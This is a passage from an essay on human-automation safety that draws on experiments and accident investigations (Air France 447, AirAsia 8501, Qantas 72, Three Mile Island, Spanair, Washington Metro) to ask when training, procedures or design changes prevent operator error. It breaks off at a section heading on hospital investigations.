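Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, tested whether knowing how a device works helps people operate it. They taught 40 people ten procedures for making a light flash on a small control panel with switches, buttons and lights. Two procedures were for normal operation and eight were for malfunctions. Half the people learned the procedures by rote, while the other half first studied a diagram and a short description, borrowed from *Star Trek*, in which the panel fired a starship's "phasers". Power flowed from the ship through a booster into two accumulators, and a selector switch decided which accumulator supplied the phasers.

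The people who had studied the description learned each procedure in 194 seconds on average, compared with 270 for the rote group. A week later they responded correctly in 79 per cent of the trials, compared with 71 per cent for the rote group. The experimenters had put pointless steps into some of the procedures. After a week, the description group skipped these steps in 48 per cent of the cases where they could, and the rote group in 16 per cent.

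These gains are useful, but people spent about 19 minutes learning the description and saved less than 13 minutes on the procedures. If the job had consisted only of those ten procedures, a trainer short of time could reasonably have left the description out.

The difference was much larger when nobody taught the procedures. In a second experiment, ten people had to work out for themselves how to make the light flash. The five who had studied the description needed an average of 7.4 actions to find their first procedure, which takes at least seven. Four of the five in the rote group first found an easier procedure that takes only five actions, but needed an average of 26 actions to do so. When the experimenters then introduced malfunctions, the description group needed about 9 actions per malfunction on the first pass, and the rote group about 23. Some of the rote group decided that the device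 was random or that the experimenters were tricking them.

By their third pass through the malfunctions, the rote group needed only about eight actions. Trial and error can therefore make up for a missing mental model as long as mistakes are harmless and the same faults recur, but an operator in an emergency usually has neither advantage.

### Which knowledge helps

A reasonable objection to teaching operators more about their machines is that the extra knowledge often makes no difference. Kieras and Bovair point out that almost everybody can use a telephone without knowing how the network connects a call. In their view, knowing how a device works helps only when people have no well-practised procedure and can use that knowledge to infer what to do.

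A follow-up experiment in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model* (Kieras, 1984) supports this. It separated two kinds of information that the original description had combined. Some of the 30 participants learned which controls affected which components and how power could flow between them. Others learned about the imaginary physics behind the phasers, at similar length and with a diagram, but nothing about the controls. Participants who knew the connections needed an average of 6.3 actions to work out a procedure, whether or not they also got the *Star Trek* story. Those who had studied only the physics needed 17.7, and those who had learned nothing about the device needed 24.3. The groups without the connections had only five people each, and neither the story nor the physics had a statistically reliable effect.

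People who know the connections don't always use that knowledge. In one malfunction in the first experiment, a light showed that the main accumulator was working, so the fault had to be in the phasers and trying the other accumulator was pointless. Most people in both groups tried it anyway. They seem to have reduced the malfunction procedures to "if one accumulator doesn't work, use the other". A week later, only 11 per cent of the description group and 21 per cent of the rote group handled this malfunction correctly.

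The objection is therefore right about much classroom teaching, but it is a reason to choose carefully what to teach. A card listing the conditions under which MCAS acts would probably have helped 737 MAX pilots more than a lecture on aerodynamics.

### A thousand hours with the same computer

Airline pilots have far more training and experience than volunteers at a panel of switches, so they may have already filled such gaps. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 pilots on the flight management system, the computers that can fly a Boeing 737-300 along a route the pilots enter. Fourteen had flown aircraft with such systems for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. Each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco, while an instructor and an observer introduced failures and asked what the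 automation would do next.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with any given routine task, such as changing the route. But when asked how to abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle. This step is necessary because, below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again if a pilot pulls them back. One of the four who included it thought it was just standard procedure and didn't know what would happen without it. That pilot would have passed a test on the steps without understanding why this one was needed.

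Pilots were also asked how to switch off the automatic approach mode, which guides the aircraft down to the runway. Controllers sometimes tell pilots to turn away during an approach because another aircraft is in the way, and there may be no time for a failed attempt. Seven pilots knew no way to switch the mode off. Another seven suggested at least one method that would work and at least one that would not.

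Three of the pilots knew how the autothrottle behaved during take-off but failed to apply this knowledge when they had to stop. Sarter and Woods call this *inert knowledge*. A written exam would not reveal the problem, because these pilots could have answered correctly.

Experienced and less experienced pilots differed clearly on only three of the tasks. Pilots can be unaware of gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." This can happen because experienced pilots get by with a few methods they know well, and situations that would expose the gaps are rare. The cockpit displays also give them little feedback to correct a wrong idea.

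The sample was so small that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of pilots who would disconnect the autothrottle runs from about 6 to 44 per cent. The pilots were volunteers, and some insisted afterwards that they would have held the throttles back by hand. Sarter and Woods also chose questions on areas where earlier surveys had found trouble, so their results don't show how often pilots are wrong about the automation on an ordinary flight. But even if the true share were 44 per cent, most pilots would have left out a step they needed in an emergency.

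Airlines left much of this learning to chance. The aviation journalist Learmount describes a report on highly automated cockpits by a team co-chaired by Kathy Abbott of NASA. Most pilots told the team that they learned to handle the automation mainly on the job and took about a year to become competent. Pilots can learn a lot about routine operation in a year of ordinary flights, but they may never have to abandon a take-off at 40 knots.

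### Emergencies that nobody announces

Pilots practise emergencies in simulators, but they often know what is coming. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes a 2013 experiment in which Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 pilots on three standard training items: an aerodynamic stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. When the events came as a surprise, the pilots took longer to respond and carried out the procedures less correctly.

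The pilots may have learned to recognise the exercise rather than the emergency. It is also possible, according to the review, that they recognised the emergency but were too startled to use what they knew. The remedy depends on which it was, because a better explanation of the aircraft would do little for startled pilots, and practice in staying calm would do little for pilots who had learned only the cues of one exercise.

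A Dutch experiment published in 2018 helps separate the two. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in a simulator of a light twin-propeller aircraft that was largely unfamiliar to them. For ten, the trainers announced each failure in advance and repeated it in much the same form, as in many training sessions. They told the other ten only that something would go wrong, mixed the types of failure, and varied the wind, the timing and the side on which the engine failed.

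All the pilots then flew a circuit that neither group had practised. One engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. The pilots could still fly the aircraft at normal speed, but below about 80 knots the control surfaces could no longer counter the sideways pull of the good engine at high power. A safe landing therefore required high speed or low power.

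Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air, and three of them made it worse by adding power. If both kinds of practice had been equally good, dividing the pilots at random would have produced a gap this large only about once in 180 times. The organisers moved a few pilots between groups to balance their experience, but that is unlikely to explain the gap.

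The pilots also faced an unrelated surprise, an airspeed indicator that slowly began to read too low. Those with varied practice identified it in 118 seconds on average and the others in 136, a difference that could easily be chance with nine valid results in each group. So varied practice probably didn't make the pilots much better at handling surprises in general. It seems to have taught them how power, speed and control affect one another in this aircraft, the kind of knowledge that helped people at the panel of switches. An organisation that wants operators to handle a false airspeed reading should therefore include several forms of it in practice.

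The tests came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit would last. Still, the experiment suggests that drills like Patriot's fall short partly because they are predictable. A training department could vary its existing exercises without buying a new simulator or adding many hours, although instructors would need more preparation.

More recent work adds some evidence that pilots value this general kind of training. In *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* (2026), 11 of 13 pilots said that training helped them recognise when they had lost their sense of the aircraft's position or motion. This is a weak measure, since pilots can't report gaps they haven't noticed. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* (2025) credits training with helping to cut fatal accidents from 40 per million flights in 1959 to 0.14 in recent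 years. Aircraft, engines and navigation also improved greatly over that time, so training can't account for the whole reduction. But the decline is still a good reason to keep standard drills, which prepare pilots for emergencies that unfold as expected.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, with two copilots at the controls while the captain rested. Ice crystals blocked the *pitot probes*, the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight computers switched from Normal Law to Alternate Law, in which they no longer prevent a pilot from stalling the aircraft by pulling the nose too high.

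The copilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed, then stalled. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the trouble began. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the first failure, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA concluded that the crew failed to diagnose the stall and therefore did nothing that could have made recovery possible, as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012).

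A procedure for unreliable airspeed already existed. In cruise it mostly means holding the nose angle and engine power at known settings, since an aircraft flying steadily when its speed readings fail will normally continue to do so. Neither copilot called for it. Crews in earlier incidents had often failed to apply it too, so there was already evidence that it did not work reliably in practice. Airbus and Air France also knew the probes could ice up and had started to modify them, but not yet on this aircraft, and Europe's regulator had decided not to make the change compulsory, as AVweb reports. Until the probes were modified, passengers' safety depended on crews using the procedure.

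Better understanding might have helped in two places. A pilot who can predict what Alternate Law allows will be much more careful about pulling back. Few pilots would also have guessed that the stall warning stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots. Below that speed, the computers treated the angle-of-attack readings as invalid. When the pilot lowered the nose a little, the speed reading rose and the warning came back. To someone who didn't know this, the warning could seem to mean that lowering the nose was the mistake.

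But a gap in knowledge about the automation probably doesn't explain the whole accident. Every pilot learns to lower the nose in a stall, and the warning had already sounded for almost a minute. The copilots may have known this but been unable to act on it. AVweb's summary mentions a breakdown in cooperation and a loss of "cognitive control", and neither copilot had trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Nobody can now say how much each of these contributed. An extra lesson on control laws would probably have helped less than practising an unannounced loss of airspeed at cruising altitude, which would have trained pilots both to recognise the problem and to fly by hand.

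The BEA recommended better simulators and more realistic exercises, according to Flying. Many authorities began to require *upset recovery* training, in which pilots practise regaining control of an aircraft that has stalled or rolled too far. This took preparation because simulators had not been built to reproduce a full stall accurately, and a pilot who practises on an unrealistic stall may learn to expect the wrong thing. Flight Safety Foundation describes a 2013 experiment in which test pilots judged four simulated stalls. Forty Boeing 747 pilots trained on them and were then checked on a version specific to the 747. *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) looked for a technique pilots could use against the effects of startle itself, and for a way to teach it.

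### AirAsia 8501

On 28 December 2014, an Indonesia AirAsia Airbus A320 stalled and fell into the sea off Indonesia, killing all 162 people on board. The trouble started with a cracked solder joint in the system that limits rudder movement. This system had failed 23 times before, according to AVweb's *Air Asia Report*. When it failed again during the flight, someone in the cockpit tried to reset it by pulling a circuit breaker, which Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* describes as outside the recommended procedures.

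The captain had met the same fault three days earlier, while the aircraft was pushing back from the gate, and had called maintenance. Cutting the power to a flight computer at its circuit breaker can do little harm on the ground. AeroInside's *Indonesia Asia A320 over Java Sea on Dec 28th 2014* explains that doing so in the air disconnected the autopilot and put the controls into Alternate Law. The rudder moved two degrees to the left and the aircraft rolled to 54 degrees. Neither pilot used the controls for nine seconds. The first officer then pulled the nose up. The captain told him to "pull down", and the first officer apparently took this confusing order to mean that he should keep pulling. The captain had more than 20,000 flight hours, but that experience did not enable the crew to predict what cutting the power would do or to recover from it.

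Whether the AirAsia accident was a recurrence of the Air France accident depends on how the cause is described. If the cause was iced probes, it was not a recurrence, and the new probes that regulators ordered after the first crash could not have helped prevent the second. "Poor training" is too broad a description, because it would cover many other accidents as well as these two. More specifically, both crews lost the automatic protection against stalling and had not practised flying without it, and on that description the second accident was a recurrence. Fighter Sweep quotes a statement in an AirAsia training manual that the aircraft's control laws "eliminate the need for upset recovery maneuvers to be trained".

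Some evidence counts against this, though. *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity* mentions a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, in which a Colgan Air crew also pulled back on the controls in an unexpected stall and overrode an automatic system designed to lower the nose. That aircraft was a turboprop without Airbus's control laws, so pilots can evidently make the same mistake without having relied on them. Surprise may therefore explain more of all three accidents, and the Airbus modes less, than comparing the two Airbus crashes suggests.

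AirAsia 8501 also provides very little evidence about whether the new training works, because its pilots had not received it. Rappler quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that the crew had no upset recovery training on the A320, and Payload Asia notes that Indonesia's regulator did not require it. The lesson from the Air France crash had reached many countries by 2014, but the same type of accident was still possible in the others.

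### When the machine is too complicated to predict

Some engineers doubt the assumption behind all of this, that a person can learn to predict the machine. In *Operator directed common conceptual models for advanced aircraft automation*, Vakil and Hansman (2002) traced some of pilots' errors to the lack of any simple, consistent model of the automation. Pilots had been inventing their own models. Vakil and Hansman concluded that designers needed to change how they develop such systems and explicitly address the operator's needs. If they are right, a training department can't fix the problem, because it has no good model to teach.

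How hard a system is to learn depends less on how many functions it has than on how much they interfere with one another. A system with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible states (2¹⁰), too many for anyone to learn one by one. If each setting affects only its own function, an operator can predict every state from ten facts. But if any two settings can change each other's effect, there are another 45 pairs to learn (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and combinations of three or more may add others. The Patriot standby precaution added only one such interaction, which turned an order to prepare into an order to fire.

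Designers can also reduce how much operators have to remember. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001) argue in *Five Common Design Errors and How to Avoid Them* that the reliability of pilots' work with automation depends on how many sequences of actions they must memorise. Sarter and Woods found an example in the display that guides pilots down to the runway. When the radio signal for the descent failed, the pointer disappeared, and some pilots took several minutes to notice although they were looking at the instrument. A visible warning in the pointer's place would be a better fix than training pilots to watch for its absence, because people are bad at noticing that something has gone.

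This objection is strong for machines with many interacting modes, but changing the design does not always reduce what operators need to know. Airbus's stall protection is a design change that makes the aircraft safer and easier to fly on almost every flight. It also gives pilots less reason to practise for the rare flight on which it switches off, an irony of the kind Bainbridge described. Designers who add a protection should therefore consider what operators will face when it is off, and trainers should let operators experience that state before they meet it in service.

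An organisation can use a fairly simple test to find out whether it has a training problem or a design problem. It can write a short description of what the system senses, what it controls and when its behaviour changes, teach this to some experienced operators, and ask them to predict what will happen in situations they haven't practised. If they mostly get it right, the earlier training left something out. If they still get it wrong after two or three rewrites of the description, more teaching is unlikely to help, and the engineers should simplify the system.

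## Procedures that worked, and procedures that were lost

Operators can sometimes cope with a machine they cannot predict if somebody else has already worked out the right action. In December 2008 a Qantas crew switched off part of a failing unit within half a minute, following a procedure that Airbus had written after an accident in October. The pilots did not know why the unit had failed, and the investigators never found out. This is probably the best evidence against the view that new procedures don't work. Other procedures that were no worse failed to prevent accidents because the people who needed them had never received them or did not use them.

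### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth at 37,000 feet with 315 people on board. It had three *air data inertial reference units*. The air data part supplied airspeed, altitude and angle of attack, and the inertial part supplied attitude and movement. One unit began sending false values among the true ones. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots received false warnings that the aircraft was stalling and that it was flying too fast. Two minutes later the flight control computers pushed the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but the drop threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 119 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

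According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011), the computers normally averaged two angle-of-attack readings and checked them against a third. If one of the two jumped, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted whatever came next, so a single false spike did no harm. But if another spike was present when the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers treated it as real. Just before the dive, a false reading of 50.6 degrees raised the average to 26, and the computers pushed the nose down to escape a stall that did not exist.

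The pilots could have prevented this only by switching off the air data part of the faulty unit during those two minutes, and the ATSB thought nobody could reasonably have expected them to. A330 pilots carry out nearly all their emergency procedures in response to messages on a central display, and none of the many messages these pilots saw before the dive reported an air data fault. The unit did detect that its inertial data was bad, but the pilots had no reason to connect any of their problems with a danger to the flight controls.

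Airbus made that connection for crews in a bulletin on 15 October, eight days after the accident. Crews who saw a message reporting an inertial fault, or a red attitude flag on a pilot's display, had to switch off the air data part of that unit and then the inertial part. The unit could not detect the air data fault, so the inertial fault served as the signal to act on it. ATSB (2011) records that European and Australian regulators made the procedure compulsory in November. Qantas issued an order to its A330 pilots on the day of the bulletin, then covered the procedure in simulator sessions and checks on normal flights.

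### Twenty-eight seconds

On 27 December a unit of the same model failed on another Qantas A330, 39 minutes after the aircraft left Perth. The autopilot disconnected after four seconds. The crew found the right procedure and switched off the air data part 28 seconds after the failure began. They returned to Perth and landed normally.

The procedure still didn't stop all the false data. The crew had also pressed the button for the inertial part, and its OFF light came on, but the unit kept sending false inertial data until after the landing. At one point it reported a ground speed of 1,000 knots, and fault messages kept scrolling up the display. Airbus had amended the procedure earlier that month, telling crews to turn a separate rotary switch if the OFF lights failed to come on. This crew's lights worked, so the procedure didn't tell them to turn it. On 4 January 2009 Airbus issued another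 bulletin telling crews to turn the switch every time.

It is also unclear whether the crew prevented an accident. The flight recorder shows no false angle-of-attack readings in the 28 seconds before they switched off the air data. The same kind of failure had occurred in September 2006, on the aircraft that later flew as flight 72. That crew got false stall warnings for half an hour before they switched the air data off, and the aircraft never dived. The December aircraft might therefore have been fine without the procedure. But the crew did everything Airbus had hoped, and they removed the danger of a dive from that unit's data.

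This procedure was easier to carry out than the one for the 737 MAX. A message identified the faulty unit within seconds, and Airbus had tied the procedure to that message, so the crew did not have to choose between several plausible checklists. They then had to press two buttons while the aircraft was flying normally at 36,000 feet. They faced no hidden difficulty like the MAX's trim wheel, and switching off a healthy unit by mistake would have done little harm, since two others were still working.

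It also helped the December crew that the procedure was only ten weeks old. According to the ATSB, this failure had happened three times in more than 128 million hours of unit operation. With three units on each aircraft, that is about once in 14 million flying hours. A pilot who flies 800 hours a year would expect to meet it once in roughly 18,000 years. It is hard to keep pilots practised for something that rare, but the airlines did not have to for long because Airbus changed the software. It removed the step that held a value for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next one, and it made the software reject an erratic sensor's unit for the rest of the flight. Qantas had an interim version on all its A330s by November 2009.

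### The instruction that nobody sent

In the late 1970s, some American nuclear plants badly needed an instruction of this kind, and a few engineers already knew what it should be.

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps circulate water through the core at a pressure high enough to stop it boiling. A tank called the *pressuriser*, partly filled with steam, keeps the pressure steady, and a relief valve at the top opens if the pressure gets too high. Operators used the water level in this tank to judge how much water the whole system held. Their training also taught them not to let the tank fill with water, because without a cushion of steam the pressure can surge.

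On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Derivan, the shift supervisor on duty, describes the event in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, and the relief valve opened and then failed to close. As steam escaped, the pressure fell far enough for water elsewhere in the system to boil. The steam bubbles pushed water into the pressuriser, so the level there rose even though the plant was losing water. The operators concluded the system had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling pumps. After about 20 minutes they closed a second valve, which stopped the leak. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and the event had no serious consequences.

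The manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, and the regulator, the NRC, both investigated the event, but neither told other plants what operators should do if it happened there. Early in 1978 an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned colleagues that the same event at full power could well uncover the core, and asked for more precise instructions for operators. Others in the company worried that running the pumps for longer might fill the system completely, and nobody settled the question. An NRC official and an engineer at another utility had separately noticed the danger. Relief valves stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before 1979, and the company did not tell its customers about those failures either.

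At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979, the same type of valve stuck open on a reactor near full power. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve had closed. More than 100 alarms went off in the early stages. The emergency pumps started automatically and delivered 1,000 gallons a minute, but the operators saw the pressuriser level rising and cut the flow to less than 100. The leak went on for over two hours and much of the core was destroyed, although little radioactive material escaped from the site. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the core would have survived even with the valve open.

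Derivan's title gives his view of who was at fault. His own crew had made the same mistake, so he had a personal reason to take the operators' side, but the shared mistake also strengthens his case. Two crews at different plants misread the same gauge in the same way, which suggests that the cause was what they had learned rather than who was on shift.

The missing fix was purely procedural and could have been a one-sentence instruction not to cut back emergency cooling because of the pressuriser level alone. It might still have failed, because the operators' training encouraged the opposite. But following it would have taken little effort, since the pumps started automatically and the operators only had to leave them running.

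### Starting from the symptoms

Before Three Mile Island, nuclear plants had separate emergency procedures for different accidents, such as a broken steam pipe or a leak of reactor water, so the crew had to diagnose the accident before they could look up what to do. A wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* (Lochbaum, 2016) adds that even a correct diagnosis did not always help much, because the procedures gave little guidance when the equipment they called for was broken or unavailable.

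The industry responded by writing procedures around symptoms. Whatever has gone wrong, the crew checks a short list of functions that keep the plant safe, such as whether the core has enough cooling and whether its heat has somewhere to go. If one of these is in danger, they restore it and can look for the cause later. Under these rules, a crew may reduce emergency cooling only if several readings agree that the reactor has enough water and pressure. At Three Mile Island the pressuriser level was high but pressure was falling, so the operators would have had to leave the pumps on even if they knew nothing about the valve.

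Airbus's bulletin worked in much the same way, since a crew who saw the inertial fault message could act on it without working out what had gone wrong. Its weakness is that different accidents can have the same symptoms. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the new guidelines, raised this concern, though it concluded that the guidelines could be effective in theory.

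### Where crews still had to think

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, examined whether operators using such procedures could manage by reading and carrying out each step, or still had to work out what was happening. They filmed crews at two plants during regular simulator training, with up to 11 crews taking part in each emergency, and analysed 38 performances. Two of the emergencies were versions of a leak into a neighbouring system. The other two combined the loss of the reactor's normal way of shedding heat with a leaking relief valve.

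In all four scenarios, the crews reached points that the procedures did not fully cover. In one leak scenario, a step required them to find and isolate the leak but gave no guidance on how. In the other leak scenario, the plant had a procedure for that type of leak, but crews could not always get to it by following the references from one procedure to the next. Most crews searched for the leaks anyway, using diagrams and alarm printouts, while working through the required steps.

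The leaking relief valve was harder to spot because the crews were also cooling the reactor on purpose, which produced similar readings. A crew had to notice that the cooling did not explain everything they saw. Most did, but two crews in one version attributed the leak's symptoms to the cooling.

In that same version, the crews restored the water supply to the steam generators, and the rules then required them to return to the procedure they had been following. Some of its steps would have cut off the water again. Most crews noticed this and skipped those steps. They were right to, and the plant's background documents already described the problem and left it to the operators' judgement. An auditor checking their actions against the written steps might still have marked them down.

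But crews could also rely too heavily on the procedures. In the other version, a note allowed them to start a safety system if conditions "degraded". Most crews did not recognise this as a choice, and few showed signs of weighing its benefits and drawbacks. Most let conditions worsen to a threshold with a more explicit instruction.

Roth and colleagues report that at least one crew in each scenario, or about 10 per cent, had difficulty finding the source of the problem and dealing with it. This is weak evidence of how often crews would struggle in a typical emergency, because the researchers chose scenarios that were hard to diagnose. They also had no comparison group using the older procedures, so the study does not measure how much the new ones helped. It does show fairly clearly that operators cannot simply follow the steps. The crews usually coped because they understood the plant well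 enough to fill gaps in the procedures, so a utility would be making a mistake if it taught operators less about how the plant works because it had better procedures.

### The take-off warning

The operators in these simulators had their procedures in front of them, but some good procedures never reach operators, and others fall out of use after a few years.

On 16 August 1987 the crew of Northwest Airlines flight 255 tried to take off from Detroit without extending the flaps and slats, the surfaces that give a wing extra lift at low speed. Their aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-82, had a horn to warn pilots of this mistake, but it did not sound because the warning system had no electrical power. Investigators could not establish why. The crash killed 156 people, two of them on the ground. McDonnell Douglas then advised airlines to test the warning system before every flight. A pilot can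 do this in seconds by pushing the throttles forward and listening for the horn while the aircraft is parked.

The Spanish airline Spanair started flying in 1988, after the manufacturer sent out this advice. Twenty years later its crews tested the system before the first flight of the day but not before every departure. On 20 August 2008 the crew of a Spanair MD-82 at Madrid returned to the stand because a temperature probe was overheating. Mechanics cut the power to the probe's heater, and the aircraft left again. The pilots, running late, did not set the flaps and slats, despite several checklist items that should have caught the omission. Again no warning sounded. The aircraft crashed just after take-off, killing 154 of the 172 people on board.

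The heater was not supposed to work on the ground. A single faulty relay could have both switched it on and disabled the take-off warning, but the Spanish investigators could not prove this. If the relay was at fault, the warning had already failed when the aircraft came back to the stand, and a test before the second departure would very probably have revealed the failure. Europe's aviation regulator made the test compulsory before every flight that autumn, 21 years after the manufacturer had first recommended it.

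An airline might think a daily test was enough, because no single airline could learn from its own experience that the extra tests were worth doing. It would have to rely on the manufacturer or a regulator to tell it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft makes five flights a day and that the warning system fails in one out of 10,000 stops between flights. If crews test it only in the morning, about one take-off in 5,000 will go ahead without a working warning. Suppose also that one crew in 10,000 forgets to set the flaps. Both failures would then occur together on about one flight in 50 million. An airline with 50 of these aircraft would have an accident about every 550 years, while a world fleet of 1,000 would have one about every 27 years.

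At airlines that did test the warning system before every flight, some crews presumably found that it had failed and had mechanics repair it. Investigators don't study flights that leave late after a repair and arrive safely. They mostly see cases in which a check was missing or failed, so accident reports make procedures of this kind look less useful than they are.

### The track-circuit test

The Washington Metro lost a procedure that its own engineers had devised. Its automatic train control divided the track into sections, each with a *track circuit* that detects whether a train is there. If a circuit fails to detect a train, the system treats the section as empty and may send the next train into it. This happened in June 2005 in the tunnel near Rosslyn station, and train operators avoided a collision only by braking manually.

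The engineers found that a circuit could pass the standard test and still fail to detect a train. In that test, technicians placed a metal connection across the rails, which simulates a train, near the ends of the section. The engineers devised a better test that also placed it in the middle. This was a good response to a near miss because they had found a weakness in how the Metro checked its circuits generally, well beyond the one faulty circuit at Rosslyn.

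But the Metro did not make the better test part of routine maintenance across the system. In June 2009 a crew replaced a component of a track circuit near Fort Totten station, and the circuit stopped detecting trains reliably. Five days later it failed to detect a train that had stopped there, and the train behind ran into the stopped train at speed, killing nine people. The NTSB concluded that the 2005 test would have exposed the fault if the crew had used it after the replacement. It listed the Metro's failure to adopt the test systemwide as a cause of the accident.

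The Metro's case is in one way more troubling than Spanair's, because the people who devised the test and the people who needed it worked for the same organisation. Spanair had to learn from another airline's accident, through a message that a manufacturer wrote before Spanair had any flights. At the Metro, the second group was replacing parts on a different line four years after the first group worked on a problem at Rosslyn, and nothing in the second group's normal work required them to know about the first.

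### Drift

People can also gradually stop following a procedure that they all still have a copy of. In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described how this happens. Managers keep trying small changes to save money, and staff keep trying them to save effort. Most of these changes do no harm. But people see costs and effort every day and don't see the limit of safe operation, so the changes tend to move an organisation closer to that limit, and people find out where it was when they cross it. This can happen without anyone being careless, and anyone who tries to work more strictly will probably look slow or fussy.

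Scott Snook, an American army officer, used the term *practical drift* for the way people's practice slowly moves away from the written rules. His book *Friendly Fire* (2000) examined an accident in April 1994, when two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people on board. Written orders barred aircraft from entering the protected zone until fighters had searched it. The helicopter crews had long been flying in earlier because their work required it. They also kept using the identification code for flights outside the zone instead of switching to the one for flights inside it. Neither habit caused trouble for years. But the fighter pilots still expected to be the first to enter, so when they found unknown helicopters that did not return the right code, they had reason to think the helicopters were hostile.

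In Snook's account, each group's habits made sense locally but became dangerous when the groups suddenly depended on one another, because each assumed the others were following the written orders. An organisation can easily miss this danger if it asks only whether a team's shortcuts have caused that team any problems. It also needs to ask who else relies on the step the team has dropped.

Snook thought that stricter rules, the usual response to such an accident, can start the process again. Rules written just after a disaster suit the worst case and seem excessive on an ordinary day. The more excessive they seem, the sooner people begin to work around them.

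Some departures from a rule are justified. The crews who refused to cut off their own cooling water were departing from written steps, while the operators at Three Mile Island did harm by holding to what they had learned about the pressuriser. The crews' departures were justified because they knew what the steps were for and could see that the purpose no longer applied. A pilot who skips the take-off warning test because the horn always sounds has misunderstood the test's purpose, which is to detect when the horn has failed. Writing the reason beside a rule takes a line of text and helps people both to keep the rule and to recognise when they shouldn't.

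### Making a procedure last

The take-off warning test and the Metro's track test were well designed. Each was short, gave a clear result and could find a fault before anybody was in danger. In that respect, they had as good a chance of working as Airbus's procedure. But there was nothing to make anybody notice when people skipped them.

The most reliable remedy is probably to attach a procedure to something that happens anyway. If the Metro's form for replacing track equipment had included a box for the reading from the middle of the section, a supervisor could have seen that the box was empty. If regulators had made the take-off warning test compulsory in 1987, Spanair would have had to include it from its first day of flying. Airbus's procedure became compulsory in Europe within five weeks. But a legal requirement only gets a procedure into the manual. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight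 302 had a compulsory procedure, and the aircraft still crashed.

Somebody also has to observe what people do. An airline can put an observer in the cockpit for a few dozen departures and count how often crews test the warning. If they skip it on a third of flights, it is worth finding out whether the test comes when they are always busy with something else before reminding them to do it. Moving the test by two minutes might achieve more than another memo. In northern Iraq, comparing the orders with a few weeks of flights would have shown that the helicopters were entering the zone first.

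All this takes continuing effort, which is hard to justify for an event that a pilot might meet once in thousands of years. For the A330, Airbus needed crews to remember the procedure only until airlines installed the new software, and it planned to cancel the bulletins then.

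## Why investigations recommend weak actions, and how to tell whether a fix worked

Airbus could treat its A330 procedure as temporary because it also controlled the software that would replace it. Many investigators have no control over the machine, and they often recommend training, reminders and new rules instead. The best evidence of this comes from health care, where researchers have counted thousands of hospital recommendations by type.

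The share of weak recommendations in hospitals is a poor guide to the share in automated driving. Hospital staff still do much of the work by hand, so more accidents start with something a person did than in cockpits and control rooms, and a hospital can rarely redesign the equipment it buys. A company that runs its own software can change thousands of machines in under two weeks, as Waymo did with its school bus update. The reasons hospitals choose weak recommendations probably carry over better, since airlines and army units also operate machines that somebody else designed.

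### The action hierarchy

The best-known action hierarchy in health care comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs, which runs hospitals for former members of the armed forces. It sorts corrective actions into three levels. The hospital examples below are from Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues (2025), in *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?*

| Level | Typical actions | At the chemical plant | In a hospital |
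|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Changes to a building, controls that block a wrong action, simpler processes, standard equipment | A device opens the cooling valve at 70 degrees in either mode | The electronic record lets only senior doctors alter the criteria for an emergency call |
| Intermediate | Software changes, checklists, more staff, fewer distractions | The panel shows temperature and valve position in separate fields | Managers review the ward's short safety meetings to give them more structure |
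| Weak | Training, new procedures, warnings, double checks | The manual tells technicians to check the letter | The team shares what it learned with the department |

Most procedural fixes rank as weak and most engineered fixes rank higher, but there are exceptions. A warning on a display is an engineered fix, but it ranks as weak because somebody still has to notice it and act. Direct involvement by an organisation's leaders ranks as strong, even though it is not an engineered fix.

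The preference for engineering fixes predates its use in hospitals. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, traces it to industrial hygiene, where guarding a machine or removing a toxic substance protects workers whether or not they change their behaviour. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH) has its own ranking, which puts removal of the hazard at the top and groups training, rules and most reorganisations of work as "administrative controls". Health researchers treat these controls as the weakest level.

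### What hospital investigators recommend

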